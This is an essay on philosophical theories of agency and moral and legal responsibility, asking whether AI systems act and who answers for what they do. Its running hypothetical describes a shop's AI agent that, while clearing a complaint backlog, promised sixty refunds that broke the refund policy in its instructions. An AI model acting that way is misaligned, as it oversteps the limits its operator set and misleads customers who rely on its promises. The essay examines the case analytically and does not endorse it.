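# Levels of agency and who is responsible for what AI systems do

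## What does it mean to say that an AI system did something?

Agency is the capacity to do things, as opposed to having things happen in or through oneself. The philosophy of action studies what this capacity consists in and which beings have it. This matters to ethics and law because people usually want to know who did something before they decide who should answer for it. For a long time the hard cases were animals, young children and corporations. Software became another when companies began selling language models that carry out whole tasks, sending messages and changing records without a person approving each step.

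In a hypothetical case, an online shop sells kitchen appliances and allows refunds only within thirty days of purchase. It runs an AI assistant built on a language model that it licenses from a developer. The assistant can read complaints, look up orders, send replies and mark complaints as closed. One Friday evening the manager tells it to clear a backlog of 400 complaints, and by Monday the queue is empty. But sixty of the replies promise refunds to customers whose thirty days had run out, even though the refund policy was in the assistant's instructions. One of these customers, trusting the reply, has thrown away her broken coffee machine and bought another.

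When the manager says "The assistant did it," he might mean only that the assistant caused the promises. It produced the replies, and without it nobody would have received them. The server logs can show this. But the manager's own instruction also caused the promises, and causing something is not the same as being at fault for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion, but blaming them seems inappropriate.

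Or he might mean that the assistant was trying to close complaints and offered refunds to do so. Logs from one weekend would not show this. We would need to know how the assistant's behaviour changes with circumstances, for instance whether it would have tried vouchers if customers had kept complaining after it offered refunds.

A stronger claim is that the assistant acted for reasons, meaning that it promised the refund in light of the customer's anger, the instruction and the policy. Acting for reasons requires more than pursuing a goal, since a thermostat arguably steers towards a temperature without treating anything as a reason for or against doing so. Finally, the manager may mean that the assistant is to blame, perhaps implying that he himself is not.

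### Behaviour, action and the "AI agent"

When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks, the kick is *mere behaviour*, meaning movement or output that happens in or through a system without being something the system does. *Action* is behaviour that one can attribute to an agent as its own doing. The same outward movement can be either. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a person's head may move passively, or she may move it herself to signal agreement or to shake an insect off her ear. What makes behaviour count as action is disputed.

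An agent is a being with the capacity to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, this covers nearly everything in a very loose sense, since any two things that affect each other can be said to act on each other, as acid acts on metal, but philosophers usually mean something narrower. The standard conception, which goes back to work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s, explains action through *intentional* action, and ties intentional action closely to acting for a reason. On their version, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. For example, someone turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar was unintentional, but it is still something she did, because it was the same event as turning on the light, which she did intentionally.

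If the shop's assistant intentionally sent a soothing reply but never registered the purchase date, then breaking the refund policy was something it did, though unintentionally. If nothing it produced was intentional under any description, then on the standard conception it did nothing that weekend, and the sixty promises were mere output, like text from a printer. Some philosophers disagree, holding that there are simpler kinds of agency, which creatures can have without beliefs, desires or any other mental representations.

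"AI agent" is an industry term for a model that runs in a loop with tools and a task. The model produces a step, such as a request to look up an order, the surrounding software carries out the step and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The shop's assistant is clearly an AI agent in this sense, but that does not settle whether it has agency.

People in the field disagree about what it means to call an AI system an agent. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a May 2026 symposium held by the Canadian research consortium IVADO, records several positions. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, observed that computer scientists use "agent" for systems that perform goal-directed tasks with external tools, whereas philosophers expect an agent to pursue ends of its own. He worried that using the same word for both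 causes confusion about responsibility and trust. Anandi Hattiangadi of Stockholm University argued that large language models are not agents in any meaningful sense, because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data. Jeff Sebo of New York University thought it better to ask which specific capacities matter for the question at hand than whether AI systems are "really" agents. These speakers seem to disagree less about what the systems can produce than about what lies behind the output and what a system needs to count as an agent.

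### Moral agents, legal agents and beings that are owed concern

Establishing that the assistant is an agent would not settle whether it can do wrong. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is an agent because it is conscious, behaves purposefully and responds to its surroundings. But it deserves no moral blame because, at least on the usual view, moral requirements do not apply to it. A *moral agent* is an agent that has duties and can be blamed for breaching them. On the traditional account that Formosa and his co-authors describe, a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and must be familiar enough with moral concepts to recognise what morality requires, and both capacities depend on consciousness.

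Legal agency is a separate concept, which Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, defines as the ability of legal persons to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties through their actions, whether or not they intend that result. Someone who signs a lease acquires a duty to pay rent and gives the landlord a right to receive it. Fourie distinguishes this ability from *legal personhood*, which is only the status of being able to hold rights and duties. A newborn, for example, has legal personhood but cannot enter into a contract.

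The corporation is the standard example of a nonhuman legal agent. It owns property, makes contracts and sues in its own name. Philosophers have long disputed whether it is also a moral agent. As Fourie recounts it, Peter French argued that a corporation's decision rules turn the intentions of many people into a decision of the corporation itself. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members, and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense because it has no conscious mind. Courts can enforce a company's contracts without settling this dispute, so the power to change legal rights and duties does not depend on being capable of moral fault.

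A being can be owed moral concern without having either kind of agency. Nobody thinks a baby has moral duties or can sign a contract, but its interests still count, arguably as much as anyone's. Philosophers call a being that is owed moral concern a moral patient. The reverse may also be possible. Formosa and colleagues argue that today's AI systems lack even basic agency, but they do not rule out a future system with a limited form of moral agency and no consciousness. Since they think only conscious beings are owed moral concern, such a system would have duties to others, but nobody would have duties to it.

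In the shop example, whether the message gave the customer a right to her money is a separate question from whether the assistant wronged her or the shop. A court could find that she had that right by treating the promise as the shop's own act, carried out through software, without granting the assistant any legal standing. The assistant could have wronged someone only if it was a moral agent. Fourie calls both legal and moral agency in an individual non-human "controversial", and thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the threshold for moral agency. He separates the two because an entity's actions may have legal consequences even if it falls well short of that threshold.

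### Three senses of responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "agent". Much of the current vocabulary comes from an exchange between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Wolf criticised theories that hold people responsible for whatever comes from their "real self", meaning conduct that they govern by their own values. She thought that if a traumatic upbringing gave someone those values, such theories could attribute a bad act to the person only in a superficial way that falls short of real blame.

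Watson replied in a 1996 paper by distinguishing two senses of responsibility. Responsibility as *attributability* concerns whether the act expresses the agent. He did not find this superficial, because an act that issues from a person's values can reveal what he called their "fundamental evaluative orientation". Responsibility as *accountability* concerns the demands people may make of one another and how they may treat someone who fails to comply. Adverse treatment has to be fair, so accountability may carry conditions that attributability does not. Watson allowed that terrible circumstances might reduce the blame a person deserves even when the deed was fully their own.

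David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third sense. An agent is *answerable* for an act if others can ask for and assess the reasons the agent took to justify it. Shoemaker developed the scheme in his 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. As Talbert (2016) explains in a review of the same title, attributability evaluates character, answerability evaluates judgment, and accountability evaluates one person's regard for another. Answerability requires more than a motive, because the agent must be able to say why it did this *instead of* the alternative. It must therefore be able to see the facts in favour of the alternative as reasons too. Accountability requires a capacity for empathy, because to be angry at a wrongdoer in this way is to demand that they take in what they have done to someone.

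Applied to the refund case, the senses ask for different facts:

- The sixty promises are attributable to the assistant if they express priorities of its own, such as a settled readiness to placate customers whatever the rules, and not if they came from a corrupted date field.
- The assistant is answerable for them if the manager can ask why it promised a refund instead of passing the complaint to a colleague, and if it did weigh considerations of that kind, as opposed to composing a plausible explanation afterwards.
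- It is accountable if the customer could fairly resent it, or the shop fairly punish it, should the money never arrive.

Shoemaker separates the senses of responsibility because people seem able to be responsible in one sense but not another. On his account, a psychopath can deserve contempt for a cruel character, but cannot see other people's interests as reasons and so is neither answerable nor accountable in the ordinary way. With some adults who have mild intellectual disabilities, it may be inappropriate to criticize their moral judgment, but it is appropriate to ask them to feel what they have done.

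Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title, thinks there is only one kind of moral responsibility, which is answerability. She argues that if attributability required only a psychological feature that explains someone's conduct, people would be responsible for what obsessive-compulsive disorder makes them do. But nobody calls a person with this disorder a coward for being unable to leave the house, and Smith thinks this is because the person is not answerable for it. She treats accountability as answerability for violating a specific obligation to others. She concedes that she cannot prove her reading of every example. The dispute matters for an AI model whose stable tendencies amount to a character but from which it makes no sense to demand a justification. Those tendencies might ground a modest kind of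 responsibility on Shoemaker's view, but they ground none on Smith's. Whichever view is right, the three terms are still useful names for three different questions.

Holding an AI system accountable is especially difficult because it is unclear what punishing software could mean. The developer could retrain the model so that it stops promising late refunds. Moritz Schlick and some other twentieth-century philosophers would have considered that enough, since they thought that asking who is responsible means asking where to apply a motive to improve behaviour. The usual objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to R. Jay Wallace, is that we blame a particular wrongdoer for something already done, whereas the search for good effects extends to anyone our responses might influence. Retraining looks more like repair than blame. Blaming the assistant might also be unfair.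 Formosa and colleagues liken current AI systems to agents formed under strongly oppressive socialisation, because training imposes their "values" from outside and they cannot critically revise them. Wolf's worry about upbringing would then apply to the assistant with some force, if the assistant counts as someone at all.

### Degrees of agency, or a unified agent

On one view, agency comes in degrees or levels. Sebo's version has three, according to Facal's summary. *Minimal agency* involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. *Intentional agency* adds beliefs, desires and intentions. The highest level, which Sebo calls *rational agency* and others call *reflective agency*, adds the ability to examine one's own beliefs and desires and revise them in response to reasons. On such a view, "Did the assistant do it?" can have a qualified answer,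 such as "yes, as something that pursues goals but cannot reflect on them".

The rival view is that only something suitably unified can act. Its best-known defender is the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a movement is an action only if it comes from the agent as a whole rather than from some force within it. On this view, we must first ask whether the shop's system contains any single thing that could have made the sixty promises. Impressive planning or fluent self-description is not enough to show that it does.

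The choice might affect what each improvement to the model means for its developer. If agency comes in degrees, better planning or a longer memory may make the assistant more of an agent, and might change what people can reasonably expect of it and of the company that built it. The same improvements may make it more capable but no more of an agent if agency requires unity.

The shop's manager has a more immediate interest in the question. If the assistant did not act, his excuse fails in the sense he probably meant it, and the blame may lie with him, the shop or the developer. There may also be no one to blame, a worry philosophers call a responsibility gap. If the assistant did act, the manager can try to blame it, but that hardly clears him, since shops commonly have to answer for what their human clerks promise too.

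The customer can get her money from the shop on either view. But if she also wants an explanation or an apology, the difference between the views is harder to avoid. The assistant could produce a fluent apology, but whether anyone would have apologised to her depends on what kind of thing, if any, made the promise.

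## Where does mere behaviour end and action begin?

A knee jerk and a deliberate kick may move the leg in the same way. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), uses pairs like this to separate two problems. The problem of action is whether a particular piece of behaviour was something the system did or something that merely happened to it. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. Nobody doubts that healthy adults can act, so philosophers have mostly worked on the problem of action. For infants, bacteria and software, the problem of agenthood comes first, because something that cannot act has no actions to identify.

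Ordinary verbs are little help with either problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who cough, sneeze, blink or thrash about in a seizure have "done" these things in a thin sense, though they were passive throughout. Some biologists use an equally thin notion. *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) quotes Samir Okasha's "minimal concept" of agency as "simply that of doing something or behaving". If that were enough, the knee jerk would be an action. Philosophers have proposed several stricter thresholds, ranging from one that bacteria meet to one that small children seem not to meet.

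### Organisms that keep themselves going

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment. They hope nobody will dispute this description, and they draw three conditions for agency from it.

The first condition is *individuality*. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the boundary. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, and Barandiaran and his co-authors think engineers usually call robots agents in much the same observer-dependent sense. They argue that if an agent's identity depended on an observer, the observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some agents must have an identity of their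 own, but not obviously that all of them must, since a robot could get its identity from an engineer whose own identity doesn't depend on an observer.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the agent is a source of activity and doesn't just undergo what its surroundings do to it. This is harder to pin down than it sounds. We can't say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can we simply measure whether the agent or the environment has more influence over events. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it are both mostly at the mercy of gravity, and their movements differ only for a split second. The proposed solution is that an agent sometimes changes the terms of its interaction with the environment:

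dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third breaks the symmetry because, for some interval T, the system's own state alters p, which is part of those conditions. The diver's leg muscles, for example, replace an interaction with solid rock with one with empty air, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

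The remaining condition is *normativity*, which means that the behaviour must be governed by a goal or norm that belongs to the system itself. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they aren't governed by any goal or norm of hers, so they aren't actions. An agent can fail to meet its norms, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A living cell has its own norms because it is precarious, meaning that it will fall apart unless it keeps repairing itself and taking in what it needs. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for it regardless of what an observer thinks.

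All three conditions are necessary. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth serves its needs, but the kitten isn't acting as an agent because its mother does the regulating. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchange with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. "Autonomous" here means that the organisation is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others, supports at least one of the others, and would run down in isolation. Being alive is enough to make something autonomous in this sense, but Barandiaran and colleagues leave open the possibility that something non-living could qualify.

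Such a low threshold avoids the circularity of many definitions, which explain agency in terms of "acting", "sensing" or "goals" that are no easier to understand. It also helps us make sense of single-celled organisms. Fermín Fulda argues that if agency presupposes cognition, we have to treat bacteria as either automata or thinkers. He finds them too adaptive to be automata and not responsive enough to rational norms to be thinkers.

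Immune cells are a hard case for the threshold. A John Templeton Foundation report on biological agency (2023) describes a film that the biologist David Rogers made in the late 1950s, in which a human neutrophil crawls among red blood cells after a bacterium, follows its zigzags and engulfs it. This looks at least as purposeful as a bacterium swimming towards sugar, but the neutrophil is part of a person, and the person didn't chase anything. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this because they allow agents at several levels within one body. But then we can't tell whether the person did something just by finding an agent somewhere in the process.

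Sweating raises a similar problem. It changes how a body exchanges heat with its surroundings and helps keep the body alive. If a cell that pumps ions through its membrane is regulating its environment in the relevant sense, as Barandiaran and colleagues suggest, then someone who sweats seems to be doing so too. They do say that a local mechanism inside an agent can't be what drives it to act, but an ion pump also looks like a local mechanism. The three conditions seem better suited to deciding what counts as an agent than to separating what an agent does from what goes on inside it.

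In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, the philosopher Tyler Burge (2009) describes primitive agency as functional, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central capacities and not just from a subsystem. A paramecium, a single-celled creature covered in tiny hairs, swims by beating the hairs in coordination. We naturally say that the paramecium swims, not that its hairs do. It needs no beliefs, perceptions or consciousness to act in this primitive sense. Its swimming can go well or badly by natural standards, which are set by what the behaviour is for, whether or not any creature understands them.

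On Burge's account, sweating is not action because it belongs to a part of the body. It is harder for the account to exclude a sneeze, which is useful and coordinates the chest, throat and face in a precise order, even though the sneezer is passive. Burge can reply that a sneeze comes from a subsystem that has temporarily taken over. That is plausible for humans, because we can contrast the reflex with control by the rest of the brain. It is less clear what would distinguish central from peripheral control in a creature with no nervous system.

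### Movements that the agent guides

Harry Frankfurt wanted an account of action that would fit both people and simple animals. In *The problem of action* (1978, reprinted 1988), he rejected the popular idea that a movement counts as an action because of what caused it. He accepted that actions, like other events, have causes. But he thought that whether a movement is an action depends on what is going on while it occurs, not on any particular kind of causal history.

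Frankfurt began with purposive behaviour. Di Nucci explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) that, for Frankfurt, behaviour is purposive when a mechanism is ready to compensate for interference. The mechanism must also be independent of the interference, meaning that whatever explains the interference doesn't also explain the correction. The mechanism doesn't ever have to make a correction. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car still moves under her guidance if she is ready and able to intervene. Di Nucci thinks this passive control is important because, if controlling something were itself an action, we would be explaining action in terms of action.

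For Frankfurt, an action is a purposive movement guided by the agent, rather than by some mechanism with which we can't identify the agent. When the light fades, for example, a mechanism in a person's body dilates their pupils to suit the conditions. The dilation is purposive, but it isn't an action because the person isn't guiding it.

His best-known argument for this concerns a spider. A spider walking along the ground differs from one whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Stephen Butterfill, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, sets out the reasoning in *Lecture 11* of his course *Mind and Reality*. Spiders' lives contain a contrast between action and mere happening, and human lives contain the same contrast. Spiders don't have intentions or deliberate, so intentions can't explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore can't explain it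 in us either.

Butterfill once told his students that no amount of research would produce a convincing case that spiders have intentions. His notes now follow that remark with "oops!", and *Lecture 12* reopens the question with a reading from Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross's work on spider cognition. Some jumping spiders, for instance, choose a detour towards their prey before setting off, even when the route takes the prey out of view. This may not matter much to Frankfurt's argument, since he could have used a simpler animal. Butterfill thinks it is more promising to challenge the claim that the two contrasts are the same. A spider walking and a person signing a lease both differ from something pulled by strings, but perhaps for different reasons. Frankfurt's argument needs a single explanation for both, and the similarity between the cases at most suggests that there is one.

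The most serious difficulty for the guidance account is saying whose guidance it is. The web's structure guides the spider's steps, and a cattle grid guides the steps of someone crossing it. In Butterfill's example, the wheels of a motorised exercise bike guide the legs of someone strapped to it. Frankfurt doesn't count these cases because the guidance has to be attributable to the agent, but that attribution is close to what the theory was supposed to explain. Di Nucci suggests treating guidance as an ability or disposition to intervene. This clarifies what guidance is, but not which of the body's many abilities are the agent's. Burge's appeal to the whole organism might fill this gap, at least for animals.

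### Acting for a reason

In his paper, Frankfurt mainly argues against Donald Davidson's theory. Davidson holds that an action is intentional under a description only if a *primary reason* caused it. A primary reason consists of a pro-attitude, such as a desire, an urge or a moral view, towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action, under this description, is of that kind. For example, I flip the switch intentionally if I want to light the room, believe that flipping the switch will light it, and flip the switch because of that desire and belief.

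A person can have two reasons for doing something and do it because of only one. Suppose someone waters her neighbour's plants while he is away. She promised to do it, and she is also curious to see the inside of his flat. She is aware of both reasons, and either would make sense of her going, but perhaps she went only because she was curious. Davidson asked what could make one of these the reason she acted on. His answer was that only that reason caused the act. Critics have found it difficult to give an equally good answer without appealing to causes.

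Davidson also raised the most famous problem for his own view. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken and the other man falls. The climber had a desire and a belief that would rationalise letting go, and together they caused his grip to loosen. But he didn't let go intentionally, and he may not have done anything at all. For a movement to be an intentional action, the desire and belief must cause it "in the right way", and Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right way is.

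In a second kind of case, the deviation comes later in the causal chain. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man clearly acted, since he fired a gun, but he didn't intentionally kill his enemy that way. The climber is the harder case for a theory of action because nothing he did intentionally led to the fall.

Defenders of causal theories have replied that the intention must guide and sustain the movement, not merely trigger it. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, for example, require the agent to be guided by a plan embedded in her intention, which would exclude the climber, whose hands aren't following any plan. Di Nucci argues that such replies fail, and that both examples trouble us because no one controls the climber's grip or the pigs. If action requires control, he says, then a movement's causal history alone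 can't make it an action. He admits that our intuitions alone don't establish this, since a causal theory might explain control in causal terms.

The two sides are closer here than they seem, since a theory on which the intention keeps guiding the movement has adopted much of Frankfurt's idea. They still disagree about whether the guidance has to come from beliefs, desires or intentions. If it does, spiders may not act, and it is doubtful whether small children do, especially on Davidson's view that a creature needs language to have beliefs. Susan Hurley's *Making Sense of Animals* offers a less demanding notion of a reason, on which an animal can have reasons of its own without having concepts for them, provided that it can separate means from ends. For example, a toddler who can't reach the biscuits might try a chair and then tug at her father's sleeve. She keeps her goal while changing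 her method, which a reflex can't do.

### Which motives are the agent's own?

Davidson's account leaves out whether the agent endorses the desire that moves him. Frankfurt took up this question in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) by comparing two drug addicts whose addictions are equally strong. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and he wants that desire to be the one he acts on. When he takes the drug, he is overpowered by a craving he regards as alien. The willing addict is content with his craving and would try to renew it if it began to fade. He couldn't have resisted the drug either, but in Frankfurt's view he takes it freely and can be morally responsible for doing so.

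The difference lies in what Frankfurt calls *second-order volitions*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take the drug. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that leads to action. A person identifies with some motives and rejects others through these volitions. Frankfurt calls a creature without any a "wanton", and he includes animals and very young children, without denying that they act. The paper concerns free will and what it takes to be a person, but later philosophers drew on it to explain when conduct is fully someone's own.

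In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson raised the influential objection that a second-order volition is only another desire. If the addict can be alienated from his craving, he could also be alienated from his wish to resist it, perhaps because he thinks it comes from his mother's nagging. We could look for a third-order desire that endorses the second-order one, but the same question would arise about that desire, so stopping at any level seems arbitrary.

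Frankfurt had anticipated the regress and replied that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so no further question remains. In 1987 he compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has done the calculation twice and sees no reason to doubt it can stop without being arbitrary, because she expects further checks to give the same result. This shows how the regress can end without infinitely many desires. It is less convincing as an account of authority, because a person can be free of doubt about a motive that someone else has instilled in her. Watson appealed to the agent's values, meaning what she judges worth pursuing, instead of higher desires. He later conceded that people sometimes wholeheartedly pursue things they don't consider worthwhile.

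David Velleman complained more generally in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992) that the causal story leaves out the agent. In that story, desires and beliefs cause an intention, the intention causes a movement, and the person is merely the place where this happens. Nagel had expressed a related worry in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). If we describe the world objectively, as neural impulses and muscle movements, the doing of an act seems to disappear, and adding sensations and feelings doesn't bring it back.

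Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The conversation turns sour, he says cutting things, and the friendship ends. He realises only afterwards that his grievances had built up into an intention to break with the friend, and that this intention shaped what he said. His desires caused the intention and the intention caused his words, much as Davidson requires, but he feels that his resentment was speaking, not him.

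Causal theorists can reply that the agent need not appear as a separate item in the explanation. A person digests her lunch through events in her stomach, and nobody objects that this account leaves her out. Velleman thinks action is different, because agents can step back from their motives and side with some over others. He proposes that a desire to act in accordance with reasons plays this role in the mind, by adding its force to whichever motive seems to provide the better reasons. He thinks a person can't disown this desire while deliberating, because working out whether there is reason to disown it would already exercise it. This improves on a bare second-order desire, but it makes full agency depend on one rather intellectual motive, and it isn't obvious that this motive moves everyone who acts wholeheartedly.

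Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans that people fill in as they go. Someone who intends to take the early train to Leeds doesn't reconsider every hour. She turns down a nine o'clock meeting at home and works out how to get to the station. Her plans can coordinate her life only if they are fairly stable and consistent with one another and with her beliefs. Desires don't have to work this way, since she can want both to be in Leeds and to be at the meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, partly because of Bratman's work, philosophers of action now widely think that intentions don't reduce to desires and beliefs, though Davidson's older view still has adherents.

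Bratman later used planning to explain which motives speak for the agent. People have policies about their own desires, such as a policy of giving no weight to a wish for revenge when deciding what to do. Such a policy has authority because it connects what the person does today with what she did last year and intends to do next, not because it is one level above the desires it governs. Bratman thinks these connections help make her one person over time. This answers the regress better than Frankfurt's account does, although Bratman still has to add that the agent isn't at odds with the policy. Toddlers are the hard case because, according to Butterfill, two-year-olds show little interest in weighing conflicting futures, yet they plainly do things on purpose.

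### Habits, skills and Huckleberry Finn

Much of what adults do involves no reflection. An experienced driver changes gear while talking, and a pianist who attends to each finger will probably play worse. If action required conscious endorsement or a fresh decision, most of what people do in a normal day would be mere behaviour.

None of the theories has to be this demanding. Frankfurt's guidance account fits the driver well, since she will correct a missed gear without thinking about it. A causal theorist can say that she intends to drive home and that the gear changes carry out this intention. On Elizabeth Anscombe's test, as Wong describes it, an action is intentional if the agent could say why she is doing it, even if she hasn't rehearsed the answer. Bratman can appeal to standing policies. Still, people drum their fingers or fiddle with their hair for no reason they could give, and these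 movements seem to be things they do. Guidance accounts have an advantage here, though *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, finds that the existing versions have problems with passive, automatic and habitual action, and recommends a return to Anscombe.

Nomy Arpaly's example of Huckleberry Finn is a stronger objection to theories that rely on endorsement. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is theft from Jim's owner, and he resolves to turn him in. He sets off for the shore, but when two armed men ask who is on his raft, he can't bring himself to tell them. He says his companion is white and lets them think there is smallpox aboard. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

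On a simple version of the identification view, Huck resembles the unwilling addict because a feeling he rejects has overpowered him. But Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that he deserves moral praise. Over weeks with Jim, Huck has come to see him as a man with hopes and fears like his own. He is reluctant because of this, even though he lacks the theory that would let him count it as a reason. If Huck had frozen because guns frighten him, we wouldn't admire him for it. So whether he deserves praise depends on which features of the situation moved him, and he may misjudge his own motives.

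A defender of identification could use Frankfurt's later idea of volitional necessity. People sometimes find that they cannot will a certain act, and this inability reveals what they care about most. The idea partly fits Huck, but Frankfurt's examples tend to be people like Luther, who stands by his inability, whereas Huck wishes he could overcome his.

Bratman replies more simply that Huck's lie is an intentional action but not a case of *self-governance*, because it goes against the commitments by which Huck tries to run his life. This seems right about action. But if Huck deserves credit for the lie, the reply means giving up the idea that an act must be self-governed to express who someone is. Attributability in Watson's sense may therefore require less than reflective endorsement.

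### Rival definitions or different kinds of action?

The table applies the four thresholds to particular events, since a toddler can also have knee jerks.

| Event | Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and colleagues, Burge) | Guidance (Frankfurt 1978) | Reasons (Davidson) | Identification and planning (Frankfurt 1971, Velleman, Bratman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knee jerks when tapped | No: a local mechanism produces it | No: the person isn't guiding it | No | No |
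| A bacterium swims towards food | Yes | Perhaps, if the steering is the bacterium's own | No | No |
| A spider crosses its web | Yes | Yes | Probably not, though some spiders may have intentions | No |
| A toddler reaches for a biscuit | Yes | Yes | Doubtful for Davidson, who ties belief to language; yes on Hurley's looser notion of a reason | No, though Frankfurt would agree that the toddler acts |
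| A chess program moves its queen | No, on the strict reading | Disputed: it adjusts to its opponent, but the guidance may not be its own | Only if its evaluations of positions amount to beliefs and desires | No: it searches ahead, but has no policies about its own motives |

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that all AI systems meet the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues because the software is distinct from its environment, uses computational resources to affect it, and pursues the goal its programmers gave it. But the normativity condition was meant to exclude goals supplied by programmers. A chess program's own organisation, for example, is unaffected if it loses its queen. Longin's conclusion follows only from a weaker version of the conditions, which many machines would meet.

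Several of the thresholds are compatible. Frankfurt proposed both guidance and identification, and it is consistent to say that the spider acts but only a person can act of her own free will. Velleman distinguishes the fully human action that interests him from more ordinary purposive activity. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-sustaining protocells up to human autonomy. On this reading, someone who asks "Was it an action?" has to say which kind she means, and the theories of identification are mostly about a special kind.

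But this doesn't resolve every disagreement. Frankfurt claims that the contrast between acting and being moved is the same in spiders and people. If he is right, belief and desire can't be what makes human movements actions, even if they are important for explaining them. Davidson's followers have to deny Frankfurt's claim, and reserving the word "intentional" for humans isn't enough to do that. Korsgaard would also object to the arrangement, because she thinks that action at any level has to come from the agent as a whole.

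The chess program also shows that a system can pass a higher threshold without passing all the lower ones. A machine might adjust its behaviour with great flexibility, and perhaps even act on something like beliefs, without having any stake in its own survival. Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that it is an agent, while someone using Frankfurt's account of guidance could reasonably say that it is.

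## Is agency a single ladder or a set of separate capacities?

The thresholds for action seem to form a ladder, from self-maintenance at the bottom to reflective endorsement at the top. If every agent had to meet them in order, we could measure how much of an agent something was with a single number. But the chess program seemed able to skip self-maintenance. Several recent writers on AI therefore prefer an *agential profile*, which records how far a system has each of several capacities without combining them into an overall level.

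### Levels of agency

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of agency beyond learning and pursuing goals, which even a tic-tac-toe program can do. The lowest is *intentional* agency, which Sebo also described at the IVADO symposium, but the paper splits the level he placed above it into two. A *reflective* agent can accept or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions. A *rational* agent can also ask whether those attitudes are justified and adopt principles as rules of conduct.

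Suppose a woman wants a cigarette, believes the corner shop sells them and sets off to buy some. So far she needs only intentional agency. She exercises reflective agency if she wishes she didn't want the cigarette. If she concludes that the pleasure isn't worth the damage to her lungs, and makes it a rule never to buy a packet, she exercises rational agency.

The order of these levels follows from their definitions, because an agent can't reject a desire without having desires, or assess an attitude without being able to think about it. But the definitions don't cover the capacity to start a task unprompted or to act on one's conclusions, so a reflective agent may lack either.

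Long and colleagues also allow for degrees within each level. They suggest that many animals have map-like thoughts about their surroundings, a limited ability to represent their own mental states and some capacity for simple inference. On this view, such animals have a limited form of all three kinds of agency, and a typical adult human has more of each. This is already close to describing agency as a profile of separate capacities.

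In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes an evolutionary ladder of four types of psychological organisation, which he illustrates with living animals. A lizard hunting insects is a goal-directed agent, because it attends to what matters for its goal and can act or hold back. A squirrel is an intentional agent, because it can imagine alternative actions and choose between them before acting. Great apes are rational agents, which also monitor their own decision-making and understand something of what causes events. Humans are socially normative agents, who can form joint goals and govern themselves by shared standards. Each later type keeps the earlier psychological mechanisms and adds a layer that supervises them.

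This is a good reason to expect an order among animals, since evolution had to build later capacities on top of earlier ones. Engineers don't have to follow that order, because they can train a model on text by people who already had all these capacities. The model may learn to plan without ever having to feed itself. So Tomasello could be right about lizards and apes even if software doesn't fit his sequence.

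### Profiles of agency

Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives up the single order and describes a system on five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* is the tendency to seek out certain states in many different situations and to maintain them in the face of disturbance. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dung counts a system as having a goal in this minimal sense if attributing the goal helps us predict or understand what it does.
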